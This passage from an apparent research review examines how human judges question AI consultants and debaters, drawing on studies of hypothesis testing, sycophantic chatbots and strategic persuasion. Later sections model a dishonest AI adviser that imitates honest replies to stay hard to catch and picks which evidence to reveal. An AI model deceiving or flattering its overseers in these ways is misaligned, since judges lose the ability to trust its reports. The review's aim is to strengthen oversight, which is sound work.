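In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, by Markant and Gureckis (2010), 180 students learned which television antennas received channel 1 and which received channel 2. The antennas were drawings of a circle with a line through it, and the channel depended either on one feature, such as the size of the circle, or on both its size and the angle of the line. Some students designed an antenna on each trial and then saw its channel. Others watched a random series of antennas. Still others, called yoked students, each watched the antennas that one of the designers had made, in the same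 order and with the same channels.

The designers learned the rule better than both of the other groups, and the yoked students did no better than those who watched random antennas. Antennas near the boundary between the two channels are the most useful to ask about. Designers who asked about these tended to learn more, but yoked students who saw them did not. When the rule depended on one feature, the yoked students who saw the best examples were, if anything, among the worst in their group.

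One explanation is that a question is most useful to the person whose doubt it addresses. If you suspect that large circles receive channel 2, you will try a circle near the size where you think the channel changes. Someone who suspects that the channel depends on the angle of the line will learn little from watching you. *Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) favors this explanation over the simpler one that people pay more attention when they are in control. Attention is hard to rule out in the 2010 experiment, because the designers could take as long as they liked over each antenna, while the others saw it for a quarter of a second before the channel appeared.

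MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the 2014 experiment online and again found that yoked learners did worse than the people whose examples they saw. Results for the rule with two features are less settled, since choosing your own examples helped in 2010 and in the 2016 replication but not in 2014.

MacDonald and Frank also varied whether people watched random examples before or after designing their own. Those who watched first improved more and designed more useful antennas. Perhaps a judge would likewise ask better questions after reading the experts' opening arguments than before.

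An experiment about antennas is only weak evidence about judges. The learners were picking up a rule from dozens of examples, whereas a judge has to decide a single case. Yoked learners also had no way of knowing why the other person had chosen an example. A written question usually makes its purpose clear, so someone reading "When does Varga first learn about the raider?" can see what the questioner was trying to establish. Still, the experiments give a reason not to assume that reading someone else's good questions is as useful as asking your own.

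### Physicians and a diagnostic AI

"Building Medical Superintelligence" (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that compared the company's AI system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians, who question patients as part of their job. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

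The gap is large, but it doesn't show that the physicians asked worse questions. A physician could miss a tropical disease because they never asked where the patient had been, or because they heard about the trip but didn't think of the disease, having never seen a case. Both count as a wrong diagnosis. Reference materials help with missing knowledge only if the physician already has some idea of what to look up.

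Medical knowledge and good questioning are also hard to separate in principle, because people can't ask about the telltale sign of a disease they have never heard of. A yoked comparison would partly help. Researchers could give physicians the questions MAI-DxO asked, the tests it ordered and all the results, and see how many cases they got right. If physicians came close to 83% on the hard cases, the choice of questions and tests would explain most of the gap. If they stayed near 36%, they might lack the knowledge to interpret the results, or they might have trouble, like the students with the antennas, learning from an investigation that someone else had planned.

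### When the source has a side

Everyone who answered questions in these games told the truth. Rothe and colleagues' participants typed their questions to an imaginary source who knew the whole board and was always honest. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) makes the game a little more like a conversation by having one player question another, who can see the whole board and may have to interpret an ambiguous question. But the two are on the same team, so the answerer has no reason to mislead.

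People probably also find it hard to invent questions when they oversee AI systems. A judge in a debate has only two answers to consider, which makes it easier to check whether a question would distinguish them, but no easier to think of one. Battleship players knew that they only had to ask about the size, position and direction of three ships. When a judge hasn't read the story being debated, the detail that decides between the answers could be almost anything.

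In open conversation, a judge also has to work from an incomplete list of hypotheses. People may cope by considering only two at a time. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people prefer queries that settle a choice between two possibilities to ones that address all the possibilities at once. This habit does no harm in a debate between two answers, but in open conversation a judge might carefully compare an assistant's answer with one alternative and never consider a third.

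Asking more questions than seem necessary may be less of a fault in oversight than it was in the games. Once a truthful source has ruled out all the solutions but one, another question is wasted. But people judging an AI are often unsure of its replies and of whether they have thought of every possible solution, and Ruggeri and colleagues point out that looking for confirmation can make sense in either case.

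Of these findings, people's skill at recognising good questions is the least safe to apply to overseeing AI systems. To rank a question, a judge has to imagine what the reply would be if each answer were true, and that depends on who is replying. In the Varga case, the best question to ask a truthful source who knows the story would be "Why did Varga switch off the beacon?", because the reply would settle the matter and so provide a full bit of information. But a consultant who has to defend answer A will say that she was hiding from the raider whether or not it is true, so the reply would provide no information. A judge who ranked questions the way the Battleship players did would still rank this one first.

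## Positive testing and its effect on what people learn

When people test a hypothesis, they tend to ask about things that should be true if the hypothesis is true. A judge who suspects that Varga was hiding from the raider asks whether she feared raiders, not how the infirmary was doing. Psychologists call this habit positive testing. It is often a good way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong, despite a bad reputation that comes largely from one famous experiment. The evidence comes from number puzzles, interviews and internet searches, and none of it from people overseeing an AI, although two recent studies involved chatbots.

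### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, asked 29 psychology students to discover a rule about sets of three numbers and told them that 2-4-6 fits it. The students wrote down other triples, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each triple fitted. He told them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. If they got it wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

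The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students thought of something narrower. One first-year student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, got a "yes" each time, and announced that you add two to get the next number. After hearing this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She then proposed much the same rule twice more in different words. She tried unequal steps only after that, with 1-4-9, and then found the correct rule.

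Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. Nine of the 22 went on to announce at least one more wrong rule. On average, the six had tried eight triples before their first announcement, and the 22 had tried fewer than four. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no triples that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. After Wason rejected a rule, just over half of the next triples still fitted it.

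Students kept getting "yes" replies because their triples fit both rules. For example, 8-10-12 gets a "yes" whether the rule is "add two" or "increasing numbers", so the likelihood ratio between the two rules is exactly 1, however many such triples a student tries. These replies can still eliminate other rules, as 8-10-12 does for "numbers which add up to twelve", which one student announced. But to find out that "add two" is too narrow, a student has to try a triple that breaks it and still increases, such as 2-4-7. Trying 6-4-2 doesn't help, because it breaks both rules.

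Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right the next time, and the other three made no further announcement. Wason told these students that they were wrong, but a judge who settles on the wrong answer about an AI's work usually has nobody to point out the mistake.

### When a positive test is the better test

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that psychologists had confused testing cases that you expect to get a "no" with testing the cases that are most likely to prove you wrong. In Wason's task these happen to be the same, because he chose a rule much broader than the ones people think of. If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who believed in "add two" could have tried 1-3-5, a positive test, and learned at once that the belief was wrong. If the rule had been "consecutive even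 numbers", only a positive test could have exposed the mistake, since every triple that breaks "add two" also breaks that rule.

Whether a positive or negative test is better depends on how many cases the hypothesis covers, how many the true rule covers, and how much the two overlap. Suppose an overseer who can't read code has 1,000 files to run through an AI's program, and hypothesizes that the program fails on files with a space in their name and on no others. A positive test runs a file with a space in its name, and a negative test runs one without.

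In the first case, 100 files have a space and the program fails on 100 files, but only 50 files are in both groups. If the overseer picks a file with a space, there is a 50% chance that the program will work on it, which would refute the hypothesis. The program fails on only 50 of the 900 files without a space, so if the overseer picks one of those, the chance of a refutation is about 6%.

In the second case, only 50 files have a space. The program fails on all of them, but also on 450 others, because the real problem is long names. The overseer can run every file with a space and see the program fail each time, as the hypothesis predicts. Testing a random file without a space would refute the hypothesis about 47% of the time, since the program fails on 450 of those 950 files.

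| | Hypothesis covers | Truth covers | Both cover | Positive test refutes | Negative test refutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| Second case | 5% | 50% | 5% | 0% | 47% |

The general formulas are short. If the hypothesis covers a share h of all cases, the truth covers a share t, and both cover a share b, then

chance that a positive test refutes = (h − b) / h

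chance that a negative test refutes = (t − b) / (1 − h)

When h and t are equal, the two numerators are equal too, so a positive test is (1 − h) / h times as likely as a negative test to refute the hypothesis, or nine times as likely when both are 10%. Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute a hypothesis that is about the right size and concerns something that happens less than half the time. Klayman and Ha think this describes most of the hypotheses people test in real life, such as who will get a particular disease. They don't assume that people work this out. People may use positive tests everywhere because the habit usually serves them well and they rarely recognize the exceptions.

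Positive and negative tests also find different mistakes. Running the program on files with a space can only show that the hypothesis covers too much, and running it on the other files can only show that it covers too little. If the overseer plans to rename the files with spaces and then trust the program, any dangerous failures will be on the other files, so the overseer should run negative tests even if most of them find nothing.

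Having two hypotheses can make up for a lack of negative tests. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who kept Wason's rule but changed the replies. Participants heard that a triple was "DAX" if it increased and "MED" if it didn't, instead of "yes" or "no". They used even fewer negative tests than usual but did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests on that too. A judge in a debate also starts with two named answers, and could ask what should be true if A is right, then what should be true if B is right.

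People may also test hypotheses better when judging them than when discovering them. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a study of rule discovery and hypothesis evaluation, reports that students did try to disconfirm hypotheses when their task was to assess them, which is closer to what a judge does than discovering them is.

### Leading questions

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, studied positive testing in interviews. They asked 58 women at the University of Minnesota to interview a stranger. Half had to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and half whether the stranger was an introvert. Each woman chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Eleven were questions people would normally ask a known extravert, such as how to liven up a party. Ten were questions for a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?"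 The other five were neutral. Each group chose more of the questions that matched the trait it was testing for.

This preference was hard to change. In a later experiment, participants chose much the same questions even after learning that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts. Offering $25 for the most informative set of questions did not help either. Only two of the 30 women who competed for the money picked equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and Snyder and Swann chose the winner between those two by tossing a coin.

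The questions also affected how the people answering them came across. In another experiment, 40 interviewers put their chosen questions to 40 strangers. Twelve listeners then heard some of the strangers' answers but not the questions, and didn't know what the interviewers were testing. Strangers who had faced an interviewer testing for extraversion sounded more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than the others.

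These results probably make people look worse at choosing questions than they are. The list had only five neutral questions, so anyone choosing 12 had to include at least seven leading ones. Klayman and Ha add that the real fault was using questions that introverts and extraverts would answer similarly, not positive testing. An introvert can explain how to liven up a party about as well as an extravert can, so the answer does little to show which one a person is. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test for introversion, but introverts and extraverts will answer it differently.

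Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok challenged Snyder and Swann's conclusion in 1982. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) report in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* that Trope and Bassok showed participants how likely each type of person was to give each answer, and that participants preferred the diagnostic questions. Skov and Sherman found something similar in 1986 using gloms and fizos, the creatures also used in Nelson's puzzle. Their participants saw 12 features, with the percentage of gloms and of fizos that had each one, and chose two to ask about. In one version of the puzzle, 90% of gloms and 50% of fizos gurgle a lot, while 72% of gloms and 68% of fizos play the harmonica. People strongly preferred features like gurgling.

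They still preferred questions that would get a "yes" if their hypothesis was true, but this preference can be harmless. In the same puzzle, 10% of gloms and 50% of fizos wear hula hoops. For someone who suspects a creature is a glom, asking about gurgling is a positive test and asking about hula hoops is a negative one. The two questions are equally informative, because a "yes" to either one gives exactly the same evidence as a "no" to the other.

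A leading question may also mislead people who overhear it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, suggest that these listeners assume the questioner had a reason to ask it, and so treat the question itself as evidence. This could matter to the judge of a static consultancy, who reads someone else's questions.

### Collecting evidence about one hypothesis

Trope and Bassok's participants, like Skov and Sherman's, were shown both likelihoods. People do much worse when they have to look up the second likelihood themselves, as in the experiments Nelson describes. Michael Doherty and colleagues studied this in 1979 with an archaeology puzzle. Participants mostly looked up likelihoods for only one hypothesis. The researchers called this pseudodiagnosticity, because the evidence seems to support a hypothesis even though nobody has checked how well it fits the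 alternative.

Medical training doesn't seem to prevent it. Doherty and a colleague, Kern, told 65 advanced medical students about a patient with a fever and a rash who had one of two invented diseases, A and B, which were about equally common. The students could see that 84% of people with disease A get a rash. Stickers covered the figure for rash in disease B and the two figures for fever, and each student could peel off one sticker. Only the figure for rash in disease B could help them tell the diseases apart. If it was 20%, the rash would be good evidence for A, and if it was 95%, the rash would point slightly towards B. Each student did two such problems, and only 11 chose the useful figure both times.

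Doherty and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a diagnostic question when they are given the numbers, but don't think to look for missing numbers. A judge has to look for them, but after reading the quote about failing pumps in the Varga debate, a pseudodiagnostic judge would ask for more signs of trouble in the infirmary instead of asking how often the pumps fail on an ordinary night.

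People seem to ask better questions when someone names the alternative. In a 1987 experiment by Trope and Mackie, people wrote diagnostic questions when the researchers specified a rival hypothesis, but not otherwise. Good questions should therefore be harder to write in open conversation, where nobody gives the judge a rival answer.

Pseudodiagnosticity is also less fixed than the early experiments suggest. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* reports that whether people looked up the matching likelihood depended on the relevance of the first feature they learned about.

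### Strong and weak answers to the same question

Someone who asks a good question can still misread the answer. Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, found that people may consider how well a question distinguishes between hypotheses when they choose it, but give too little weight to how strongly the answer favors one hypothesis over another when they draw conclusions. In particular, they tend to treat "yes" and "no" answers to the same question as about equally informative, though one may be much stronger evidence than the other.

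For example, if a creature is equally likely to be a glom or a fizo, a "yes" to the question of whether it gurgles raises the probability that it is a glom from 50% to 64%. A "no" lowers it to 17%, because nearly all gloms gurgle. Someone who treats the two answers as equally informative will put the probability at 83% after a "yes", instead of 64%.

This mistake makes a person who suspects a glom too confident, because they give too much weight to the weak reply, which is the one that supports their suspicion. The mistake can also have the opposite effect. Half of gloms and 10% of fizos breathe fire, so a "yes" about fire is strong evidence for a glom and a "no" is fairly weak evidence against. Treating those two replies alike would make the person too ready to reject the glom hypothesis. The mistake favours a hypothesis only when people ask about features that are nearly always present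 if it is true, as with the question about whether Varga was afraid of raiders.

### Search queries that lean one way

People's beliefs also influence what they ask search engines and chatbots. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, report 21 studies with a total of 9,906 participants. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then typed a query to learn more. An assistant who didn't know the study's purpose rated which way each query leaned.

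Queries leaned slightly towards what people already believed. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, and only 9% to 34% of queries leaned either way, depending on the topic. In a second study, people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% said they had wanted to confirm a belief. This fits Klayman and Ha's point that people can run positive tests without hoping for a particular result.

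In other studies, researchers assigned the queries at random, so any later difference in beliefs had to come from the results. In one of these, 774 participants each read a ChatGPT reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The replies acknowledged the other side, but participants' beliefs still moved in the direction of their assigned query. For nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime rates, the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart.

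That study used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and a current model might give a more balanced reply to a slanted query. When Leung and Urminsky tried an AI version of Microsoft's Bing, it turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for pros and cons, although it didn't treat every slanted query this way.

In a small study of 130 people, half did a second search about caffeine before giving their final opinion. Their final beliefs were no less closely tied to their original ones than those of people who had searched once. A judge given more rounds of questioning may likewise just ask more questions of the same kind.

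### A chatbot that follows the user's guess

A chatbot may choose the positive test for the user. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with what the user seems to believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied how this affects people, using a new version of the 2-4-6 task. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, typed a guess about the rule into a chat with GPT-5.1, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another triple that fitted the true rule. They guessed again, saw one more triple and made a final guess.

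The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions across four groups. For one group, it chose triples that fitted the participant's guess, so someone who guessed "add two" might see 8-10-12. For another, it chose triples that did not fit the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third group got even numbers from a random list, whatever they had guessed. A fourth got the ordinary chatbot, with no instructions about which triples to choose.

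| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth group, whose chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one that fitted its triples to the guess. People became slightly more confident, and nearly all of them were wrong.

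This could mislead even a careful person. Suppose a user thinks that "even numbers, adding two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and that one in ten even triples goes up in twos. The chatbot shows 8-10-12. If it chose at random from the triples that fit the true rule, this one would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule, and the user would be right to raise their confidence in that rule from 50% to 91%. But if the chatbot chose a triple to match the user's guess, it would show 8-10-12 under either rule. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the user should stay at 50%.

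Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. They imagine users who follow Bayes' rule, state a guess in proportion to how probable they think it is, and wrongly assume that the chatbot's examples come from the true rule. Averaged over many such users, the probability of each hypothesis is the same after an example as before it:

average of P(h | d) = P(h)

Here h is any hypothesis and d is the chatbot's example. As a group, the users get no closer to the truth, but each user grows more sure of their own guess as they see one example after another that fits it. This happens even to unbiased users whose only mistake is to misunderstand how the chatbot chooses its examples.

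Participants couldn't propose triples, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would have tested their guesses themselves. The gap between triples that fitted the guess and triples that broke it (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance, and the much larger gap between random triples and the ordinary chatbot comes from an analysis the researchers call exploratory. People who saw random triples were also more likely to leave before the last confidence rating, which makes the average drop of 56.8 points less certain.

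Random triples worked better than ones chosen to break the guess, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that a triple chosen to break "add two", such as 2-8-14, can still be increasing, so the user can move to another wrong guess, "increasing even numbers". A random triple such as 14-2-8 rules out both guesses.

### Three questions for a judge who leans towards A

Suppose a judge is 70% confident in answer A, that Varga was hiding from the raider, and can ask one question of a neutral source who knows the story. The judge might ask a positive question, "Did Varga switch off the station's other outside lights?" If A is true, the answer is probably "yes" (say 90%). But the answer is probably also "yes" (say 80%) if Varga needed power for the pumps.

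A negative question is about something that is unlikely to have happened if A is true, such as "Did Varga radio nearby ships to warn them that the beacon was off?" There is a 2% chance that someone in hiding would do this, compared with 30% for someone who was short of power.

A discriminating question is strongly diagnostic. An example is "What happened just before Varga switched the beacon back on?" Suppose the source will say either that the raider left or that the pumps recovered. The chance of hearing that the raider left is 85% if A is true and 15% if B is true.

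| Question | Reply | Chance of this reply | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: other lights | Yes | 87% | 72% |
| | No | 13% | 54% |
| Negative: radio warning | Yes | 10% | 13% |
| | No | 90% | 77% |
| Discriminating: beacon back on | The raider left | 64% | 93% |
| | The pumps recovered | 36% | 29% |

The question about the lights can't change the judge's verdict, because A stays ahead even after a "no". Its expected information gain is only 0.01 bits. If the judge asked three separate questions this weak and got a "yes" to each, the probability of A would rise only from 70% to 77%, though three confirmations in a row might feel like much stronger evidence.

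The radio question gives the judge an average of 0.12 bits of information. Nine times out of ten the judge hears "no" and learns little, but a "yes" would almost rule out A. The question about switching the beacon back on gives an average of 0.33 bits, and the judge learns a good deal from either reply.

A positive question can also distinguish A from B. The earlier question about whether Varga knew of the raider before she touched the switch was a very good positive test of A. So a judge who has thought of a positive question only needs to check what the reply would probably be if B were true.

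The wording matters as well. The judge could have asked, "Did Varga switch the beacon back on because the raider had left?" instead of "What happened just before?" An honest source would give the same information in reply to either question, but only the first shows which answer the judge favours. A sycophantic assistant could then look for a passage that fits that answer.

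## Questioning an expert who has a side to defend

A helpful answerer often works out why someone is asking. In 1979, Clark had researchers phone liquor merchants and ask whether a bottle of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Merchants tended to answer just "yes" or "no" if the caller had first said they had $5 to spend, but more often gave the exact price if the caller had only said they wanted to buy bourbon. *Why do you ask?* (Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2015) found the same skill in a game that hid a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale behind four gates. The questioner could ask about a "dalmatian" or a "dog" but not about a "poodle". People who were asked about a dog usually revealed the poodle, since anyone looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name.

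An adviser with a side to defend can make the same inference and use it to decide what to hide. A judge who asks when Varga first learned about the raider shows a consultant which passage to avoid. Most of what researchers know about questioning such advisers comes from economic theory and from studies of people questioning other people. In the Turing tests described below, people questioned an AI, but they were trying to find out whether it was human, not whether its claims were true.

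### How imitation empties a question

Suppose the judge asks whether Varga knew about the raider before she touched the switch. As before, the true answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 if A is true (she was hiding) and 0.2 if B is true (she needed power for the pumps). This time the judge has to ask an adviser who defends B.

If B is true, the adviser can afford to answer truthfully, so it says "yes" with probability 0.2. If A is true, the truth would usually hurt its case. So 90% of the time it ignores the truth and answers as it would if B were true, with a "yes" one time in five. The other 10% of the time it answers truthfully. The two likelihoods are then

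P(yes | A) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

P(yes | B) = 0.20

A judge who starts at 50% hears "yes" 23.5% of the time and should then give A a probability of 0.27 / 0.47, or 57%. After a "no", the probability of A should be 0.73 / 1.53, or 48%. The entropies after these replies are 0.9839 and 0.9985 bits, so

EIG = 1 − (0.235 × 0.9839 + 0.765 × 0.9985) ≈ 0.005 bits

An honest reply would have given the judge 0.40 bits. Imitation shrinks the gap between the two likelihoods from 0.7 to 0.07, and when the gap is small, the information is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. The judge would need more than eighty separate questions like this one to learn as much as from one honest reply.

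| How often the adviser imitates if A is true | Chance of "yes" if A is true | Expected information | Chance of a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.40 bits | 85% |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 0.10 bits | 67.5% |
| 90% of the time | 0.27 | 0.005 bits | 53.5% |
| Always | 0.20 | 0 bits | 50% |

A cruder liar would be easier to catch. If the adviser said "no" every time A was true, a "yes" could only come from an adviser defending the truth, and the question would provide 0.11 bits of information. To be hard to catch, a dishonest adviser has to make some of the awkward admissions an honest one would make.

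The judge also has to allow for the imitation. A judge who takes the replies at face value lowers the probability of A to 11% after a "no", although this adviser says "no" 73% of the time even when A is true. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, that judge's expected score is −1.51, worse than the −1 for a judge who asks nothing.

### Ways to get the information back

The most direct remedy is to check the reply. If the judge can always look up the true answer afterwards, the question gives them about 0.58 bits, more than with an honest source. In this example only an adviser defending a false answer lies, so one exposed lie proves that A is true, and when A is true the judge catches a lie two times out of three. Even checking one reply in ten, chosen at random, raises the average to 0.06 bits. An adviser who expects every reply to be checked has no reason to lie, and if it then answers truthfully,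 the question again gives 0.40 bits.

Penalties can make rare checks go further. Let q be the chance that a lie is exposed, G what the adviser gains from a lie that succeeds and F what it loses from one that fails. Lying pays when

(1 − q) × G > q × F

If the judge catches one lie in ten, the penalty must be more than nine times the gain to make lying not worthwhile. Some evidence suggests that people respond to the prospect of a check. *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey in which people who thought their answers would be verified admitted more often that they had not voted. An AI has a similar reason to be careful only if its training has penalised exposed lies.

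A judge can also hold the adviser to what it has already said. The calculation above treats each answer separately, but an adviser who has to explain when Varga heard of the raider, who told her and where she was standing must make the answers fit each other. It also can't adjust the story later to suit whichever detail the judge decides to check. (This is the reason for a debate design in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent.)

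A rival who knows the facts can supply what the adviser leaves out, even if the judge doesn't think to ask for it. But if the two only contradict each other and the judge can't check anything they say, the judge can again do no better than Irving and Askell's coin flip. In experiments, judges have sometimes failed to get the evidence they needed even with a rival present.

### When silence is suspicious

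An adviser who can't lie may still refuse to answer. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that refusing may not help. Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, with each score equally common, and sellers can show the certificate or withhold it but can't forge it. A seller whose car scored 10 will show the certificate. Buyers then know that the remaining cars score 5 on average, so sellers with a 6, 7, 8 or 9 will want to show theirs too. That lowers the average for the rest to 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 also show theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the certificate, and buyers can treat silence as a 1.

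Frechette (2017) describes an experiment whose set-up shows how much a rule against lying can help the receiver of a message. An urn holds two blue balls and one red. A sender sees which ball is drawn and wins $2 if the receiver says "red", while the receiver wins $2 for naming the true colour. If the sender may say anything, they have an obvious reason to say "red" whatever the colour, so the receiver should ignore the message and guess blue, which is right two times in three. If the sender must either tell the truth or send no message, a sender who sees a red ball will say so. The receiver can then take silence to mean blue and always be right.

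A judge with access to verified quotes is closer to the second situation. The judge can ask the consultant to quote the passage where Varga learns about the raider, and can treat a failure to quote it as evidence against the consultant's answer, B. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the judge thinks such a passage would be if B were true. Suppose a passage supporting B never exists when A is true. If one exists 70% of the time when B is true, the consultant's failure to quote one should raise the judge's probability of A from 50% to 77%. If one exists only 10% of the time, that probability should rise to just 53%.

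Unravelling can fail for other reasons too. If the consultant has limited space, it may leave out good evidence to make room for better evidence. A consultant also rarely avoids a question by staying silent. It can instead quote something true about a related subject, as debater A did when the judge asked about the raider.

Even complete, honestly reported evidence can be of no use to the judge if the interested party chose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the trial judge both start with a 30% probability of guilt, and the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The prosecutor must report what the investigation finds but can choose its design. The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths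 of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, of whom exactly half are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

The judge in court knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly, and the investigation provides 0.28 bits of information on average. Yet the judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. The probability gain is zero because the prosecutor designed the investigation that way. A judge who asks an AI consultant, "What is your best evidence?" similarly lets the consultant choose what the judge learns. The judge can take back some of that control by asking about something specific.

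### Which claim to check

Judges seldom have time to check everything an adviser says. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, studied a listener who can check only one of two facts. The speaker knows both facts and says whatever is most likely to get a request accepted. The listener can turn down the request but can't punish a lie. In one example, an employer wants to hire a worker whose average performance in two previous jobs was good enough, but has time to interview only one former employer. In another, a consultant wants a project to go ahead whether or not it is a good idea.

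Suppose that each of the worker's two jobs has a score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and that the worker is worth hiring if the two scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the worker and calls the first former employer should hire if that job's score is at least 1/2, and will be wrong a quarter of the time. The employer does better by letting the worker choose whom to call and hiring if that score is at least 2/3. This reduces the errors to a sixth of cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better. The cutoff has to be higher than 1/2 because the worker will pick the better job.

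In other cases the speaker shouldn't choose. Suppose a worker has had three jobs, each either good or bad, and is worth hiring if at least two were good. If the worker picks which former employer to call, everyone with a single good job gets through, and the hiring employer is wrong about three of the eight possible work histories, or 37.5%. The hiring employer does better by asking the worker to name two good jobs and calling one of those former employers at random. A worker with only one good job must also name a bad one and gets caught half the time, which cuts the error rate to about 19%. The best rule without randomness is wrong 25% of the time.

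Some errors are unavoidable. If a worker must have done well in both of two jobs, three kinds of worker can make a case to the employer: those who did well in both, only in the first, or only in the second. Any single check that would convince the employer about the first kind would also convince them about one of the other two. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the chances of a mistake about these three kinds of worker always add up to at least 1. With two facts and the best rule, though, the listener is wrong at most a third of the time overall.

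Answer B in the Varga story may depend on two claims, that the pumps were failing and that the beacon used enough power to matter. A judge who asks for proof of the consultant's strongest claim will probably get a verified quote about the pumps, which the consultant could supply even if the beacon used almost no power. A judge with one request left should have the consultant commit to both claims, then toss a coin to choose which one to ask for proof of. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener has two advantages over this judge, since the listener knows which facts matter and learns the truth about whichever one is checked.

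### Judging honesty without checking

When people can't check a statement, they judge whether the speaker seems honest, and they do this badly. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports covering 24,483 judges and found that they were right 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. People correctly identified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger and less than a minute long. Police officers, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people judging the same messages.

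Judges who spoke with the person they were judging were no more accurate than people who watched someone else do the talking, but they believed more of the messages (about 65%, compared with about 56%). Judges did about as well with transcripts as with sound or video, which is mildly encouraging for people who question an AI in writing.

The 54% figure is seriously limited as evidence about questioning because most of these judges had to decide on the spot from what they saw and heard. Bond and DePaulo point out that people who describe how they discovered a lie in real life usually mention physical evidence or other people, and say it took days, weeks or months. Levine, in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022), doubts that behaviour such as avoiding someone's gaze is much use for judging whether a particular statement is true.

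Asking more questions can make people more trusting. Several studies had found that people who questioned a speaker rated that speaker as more honest, whether or not the speaker was lying, and were no better at telling lies from truth. One theory was that speakers notice the suspicion and behave in ways that look more honest. Levine and McCornack tested this theory in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (2001) by keeping the speakers' behaviour the same.

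Researchers filmed students explaining their answers to an attitude questionnaire, after an assistant had changed two of each student's four answers. The students had to defend the changed answers as their own. After each explanation, an interviewer said, "tell me a little bit more about why you answered it that way." The researchers took eight of these interviews, half of them lies, and made four versions of the tape. One kept this neutral request, one replaced it with a friendly one, one replaced it with an openly doubtful one, and one cut it out. Each of the 337 viewers saw one version. Viewers who heard the interviewer question the speakers rated them as more honest, although the speakers said and did the same things in every version.

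So the speakers' behaviour can't explain the effect. The results also didn't fit the idea that questioning makes viewers more confident in their judgement. Levine and McCornack favour a third explanation, that people take questioning as a sign that the speaker is honest, presumably because they assume a liar would have been caught. A second study, with 136 people, gave unclear results on this explanation, and a third, with 143, supported it.

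The interviewer's questions in this experiment were very weak. They asked for more about an opinion that nobody could check, so a liar could answer them as easily as anyone else. But people do ask AI systems to "explain further", and the result suggests that judges who read a finished consultancy may find the consultant more trustworthy just because somebody questioned it.

### Questions that get an admission

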